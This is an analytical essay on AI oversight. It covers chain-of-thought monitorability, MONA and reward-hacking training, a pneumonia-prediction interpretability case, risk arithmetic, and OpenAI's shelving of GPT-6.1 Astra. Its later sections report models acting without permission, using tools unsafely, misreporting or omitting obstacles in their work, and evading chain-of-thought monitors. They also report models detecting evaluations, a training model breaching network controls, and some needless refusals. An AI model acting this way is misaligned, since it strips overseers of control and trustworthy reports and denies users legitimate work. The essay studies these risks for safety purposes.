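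Whether this sacrifice is worthwhile depends partly on how readable models' reasoning would be without it. OpenAI's published results were encouraging at the time, because models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to make monitoring much harder. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI also argued that models' limited control over their written reasoning was reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its reasoning has since weakened that reassurance.

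Keeping reasoning readable also requires care during training, because penalising visible signs of a behaviour can teach a system to hide it instead of stopping it. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, automated graders accidentally used the chain of thought when scoring the model's work. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. The safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, after discussions with OpenAI staff.

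OpenAI has also published many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use, and has included results in its reports on several of its models. But it released Astra in September 2026 despite a substantial decline in readability. A company that spent more to keep reasoning readable could lose customers to one that didn't, which is a good argument for the industry-wide standard that Kokotajlo proposed.

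### Does training remove a strategy or hide it?

The best evidence that MONA can remove a learned strategy comes from an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues used it to train a grid-world agent that already always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to deliver one box. MONA must therefore have changed the agent's incentives, not merely kept it from discovering the strategy.

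For language models, it is safer to say that MONA discourages a strategy than that it removes one. Swapping nationalities showed that the MONA-trained model wasn't using them in its loan decisions, but not that it couldn't. A model might also work out a long plan in its own reasoning and take a first step that commits it to the rest, even though training never rewarded this. Farquhar and colleagues accept this possibility and say that MONA offers no guarantees. They also note that each step of a harmful plan might look best to the overseer.

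The loan task is weaker evidence than it first appears that monitoring leads models to hide their strategies. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers suspect that earlier training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality in such decisions. *Do models say what they learn?*, which its authors describe as incomplete, similarly found that a smaller model learned simple biases, such as approving every Canadian applicant, but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. Developers can therefore end up with a hidden strategy even if they never penalised the model for revealing it.

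Prover–verifier training rewards a checkable answer however the model found it, so it doesn't try to remove strategies. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also leave the strategy in place but try to make it visible. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train a model to report when its answer was influenced by a hint in the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. The model may still learn to exploit such hints, but if it reports doing so, an operator can decide whether to intervene.

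## When should an operator suppress a strategy that performs better?

When a model reports its own reward hacking, the operator still has to decide what to do about it. This is easy if the strategy is plainly a cheat, but harder if it does better on the best available test and the only objection is that nobody knows what else it might do. Medical researchers faced this choice in the mid-1990s and chose the less accurate model.

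### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, neural networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score for each patient. On another set, the networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

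The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. The data therefore did not show how asthmatics would fare without prompt, intensive treatment, which is what the hospitals needed to know.

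Suppose hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia in intensive care, where 5 percent die, but 20 percent would die at home. If 11 percent of all patients die, a model trained on past cases would predict a below-average risk of 5 percent for asthmatics and recommend sending them home. Testing the model on more cases from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because those asthmatics had intensive care too.

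Nobody could read the networks, but the researchers assumed they had learned the same asthma pattern because they were trained on the same data. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they didn't know what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

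Later work supports their suspicion. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients, the model linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the networks of the 1990s had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule-learning program missed.

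But the logistic regression may have contained some of these patterns too, and the original project did not recognise them. A readable model lets people find faults, but they still have to look for them.

### Does accuracy require an opaque model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Contrary to a common assumption, she argued, this need not reduce accuracy, particularly when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure.

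Caruana and colleagues' newer model is a good example. It calculates a patient's risk as

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one measurement affects the risk, and each fᵢⱼ shows the extra effect of a pair of measurements. A doctor can look at the curve for age or the value for asthma and redraw it if it is wrong. The researchers compared this model with a version without pairs and with three other methods, on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

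| Method | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The researchers helped to develop the method, and the differences are small, but the results are good evidence that an opaque model would have performed little better on these tasks.

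Larger models are harder to keep readable. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could examine in an afternoon. The other model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients, using the six terms that added most to each patient's risk, and didn't try to examine every term. This kind of inspection could miss a harmful pattern that affects only a few patients.

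Rudin's advice is most useful before anyone has to choose between accuracy and understanding, because a readable model that performs equally well makes the choice unnecessary. It helps less with a Go program or a general-purpose language model, because nobody knows how to match the performance of either with a readable model made of a few dozen curves.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about whether a system works than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. On this view, an operator who suppresses a better strategy only because nobody understands it harms the people the strategy would have helped.

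The pneumonia networks seem to be a counterexample, since they were accurate but dangerous. London's supporters can reply that the networks accurately predicted deaths under existing care, but nobody had shown that patients would do better if hospitals followed their recommendations. This is a good reply, but a benefit to patients is much harder to prove than accurate prediction. As Caruana points out, collecting the correct data about asthmatics would be unethical, because doctors would have to withhold treatment.

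A hospital could test a network in a shadow trial, recording its recommendations without following them. The records would have shown the network recommending that asthmatics be sent home when doctors were putting them in intensive care. No patient would have been harmed, but someone would have had to sort the disagreements by medical condition to notice the pattern.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) also argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm's results if they have good evidence that the process producing them is reliable, but that this doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on a particular result. The asthma prediction shows why the distinction matters. Caruana (2022) says the original pneumonia model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An operator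 therefore needs evidence of reliability for the decision at hand.

Zerilli and colleagues object to holding machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. Doctors aren't expected to describe the activity of their neurons, and people's explanations of their own decisions are often incomplete or wrong. The air traffic controllers who rejected a quarter of their own solutions would have struggled to justify both choosing and rejecting them. Opacity alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a person's judgement. A better reason for treating machines more strictly is that a hospital chain that installs one network repeats the same mistake everywhere, whereas different doctors make different mistakes.

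Others argue that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, however accurate it is. A patient who learned that the hospital was sending her home partly because of her asthma could object, and her objection might expose the fault. This argument is strong for medical care, bail and child welfare, where a decision can seriously harm someone who has a right to challenge it, but weak for setting the temperature of a chiller. The explanation must also be faithful, since a patient can't challenge the real basis of a decision if the hospital gives her an invented one.

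### The price of a hidden fault

An operator who can't obtain an explanation or a full trial can still compare what a strategy gains with what it might lose. If it gains g more per run than the familiar strategy, and a hidden fault costs L and occurs with probability p, it is worth using on average when

g > pL.

Suppose the gain per run, g, is 1 and the loss per fault, L, is 10,000. After 3,000 faultless runs, the fault rate could still be as high as 0.001, by the 3/n rule for clean test records. The expected loss could then be 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 per run, ten times the gain, so a cautious operator would suppress the strategy. The operator would need 30,000 faultless runs to bring the possible loss down to 1 per run.

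This calculation uses a pessimistic fault rate. A less cautious operator who began by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would now expect a rate of about one in 3,000. The expected loss would still be 3.3 per run, so this operator would also suppress the strategy, but would accept it after about 10,000 faultless runs.

Now suppose a safety filter limits the damage from any fault to 500. The worst expected loss falls to 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 per run, which leaves a net gain of at least 0.5 per run, even though the operator has learned nothing more about the strategy. With the filter, 1,500 faultless runs would have been enough to break even.

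The filter must work when the fault occurs. If it succeeds with probability r, the average cost of a fault is 500r + 10,000(1 − r). With a fault rate of 0.001, this cost must stay below 1,000 for the strategy to be worthwhile, so r must be at least about 95 percent. A filter that passes 99 percent of its ordinary tests could still succeed less often than that during a fault if it reads the same faulty sensor as the controller. The filter may also block some of the strategy's benefit. If it blocked half, the operator would only break even in the worst case.

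### Harm that can't be undone

Averages are a poor guide when an operator can't recover from a loss. At a fault rate of one in 10,000, the strategy breaks even without a filter, but the chance of at least one fault in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A company might accept this risk if it could pay for the damage out of later gains, which it can't do if the first fault bankrupts it. A hospital can't compensate for a death by treating other patients at lower cost.

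In such cases, operators can limit the total chance of disaster instead of the average loss. To keep that chance below 1 percent over 10,000 runs, the fault rate would have to be below about one in a million, and showing this would take three million runs without a fault. Few operators could collect that many, so most would instead need a proof, a reliable filter or a way to make the harm reversible.

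Failures that occur together create a similar problem. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a controller, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, the company has about one a day. If they all have the same cause, such as an unusual heatwave, it goes years without a failure and then has 1,000 in one day. The average is the same, but a crew that can repair ten controllers a day could keep up only if the failures were independent.

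Shared conditions also weaken the evidence. If all 1,000 copies run for three days without failing, the company can count 3,000 faultless runs, but these amount to only three independent trials if the fault depends on the weather and every copy had the same weather each day. Three trials rule out only fault rates above 63 percent.

### The cost of waiting

Suppressing a good strategy also loses performance. In the example without a filter, an operator with 3,000 faultless runs needs another 27,000 to break even. If the new strategy is sound, using the familiar one for those runs would give up 27,000 units, more than the loss from two faults. The pneumonia project may have given up performance in this way. If the networks' higher accuracy had carried over to real decisions, they would have recognised some high-risk patients whom logistic regression missed.

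Operators can reduce this drawback by collecting evidence where a fault would do little damage, such as in a simulator or a shadow trial. They can also use the strategy within narrow limits and widen them as faultless runs accumulate. By the 3/n rule, an operator should permit a loss L of at most about gn/3 after n faultless runs.

| Faultless runs | Largest loss to permit if the gain is 1 per run |
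|---:|---:|
| 300 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 |

The operator of Zhan and colleagues' data centre similarly handed over the cooling units in stages. OpenAI chose the same approach for GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity features, offering them first to a group of testers and planning wider access for defensive work later.

The figures in the table are too favourable if wider limits lead to new situations. Driving a car for 30,000 kilometres below 50 km/h shows little about how it behaves at 120 km/h. Strictly, the operator should start a new count for the runs that the old limits would have prevented. Gradual widening also depends on the system behaving the same way after the limits loosen, which is a reasonable assumption for a cooling controller but less so for a model that can tell when people are testing it.

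### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone than GPT-6 Astra to "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. But in tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) connects this behavior to the improvement, since OpenAI had designed the model not to give up easily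 when it met an obstacle, and a missing permission is one kind of obstacle.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment. Such a trade-off isn't inevitable. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. But with GPT-6.1, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority.

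The reasoning above strongly supports shelving it. OpenAI had already seen the fault in tests. An agent with access to a customer's files or accounts can do irreversible damage, and many customers would have been running the same model. Customers lost fairly little by waiting, since they could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

The inaccurate reports are particularly damaging to the case for release, because users need to know what an agent has done before they can undo it. Monitoring might have limited the harm instead, but it can be slow. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be training offline, reached a public chatbot through a weakness in the network's controls. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, which is long enough for an agent to send many commands.

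Outsiders can't do the calculation with real numbers, because the reports don't include how often GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority or how harmful its actions were. According to Free Press Journal, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Even a large test with no failures would have left some risk. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If a model completed that many without a failure, its failure rate could still be one in 18,000. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean about 55 failures daily.

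### What OpenAI released instead

On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. That restriction blocks one route to harm, regardless of what strategy a model learns, as long as the restriction has no gaps like the one on 20 September.

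Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour fits the case for treating irreversible actions differently. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructing it to continue on reasonable assumptions if they are reversible, and to check with the user before any irreversible or destructive action. These instructions limit the damage less reliably than a device that blocks such actions.

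*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons GPT-6.1 was shelved. The problem remains in GPT-6.2, and the published results don't show whether it is smaller than in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

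OpenAI also found more signs that the new model could tell when it was being evaluated. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a model that behaves more carefully during tests could pass them and still fail in use. thezvi infers from similar scores on the alignment tests that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. The evidence doesn't establish that, but it does give OpenAI a reason to rely more on limits that work however the model behaves.

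Caution also had a small drawback for users. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 needlessly refused slightly more often when testers gave it difficult but legitimate requests.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Who applies the inequality g > pL matters because a developer receives much of the gain from releasing a model, while customers and strangers may bear much of the loss. If the developer counts only its own losses, L will be too small, and it may release a model that someone counting everyone's losses would have held back.
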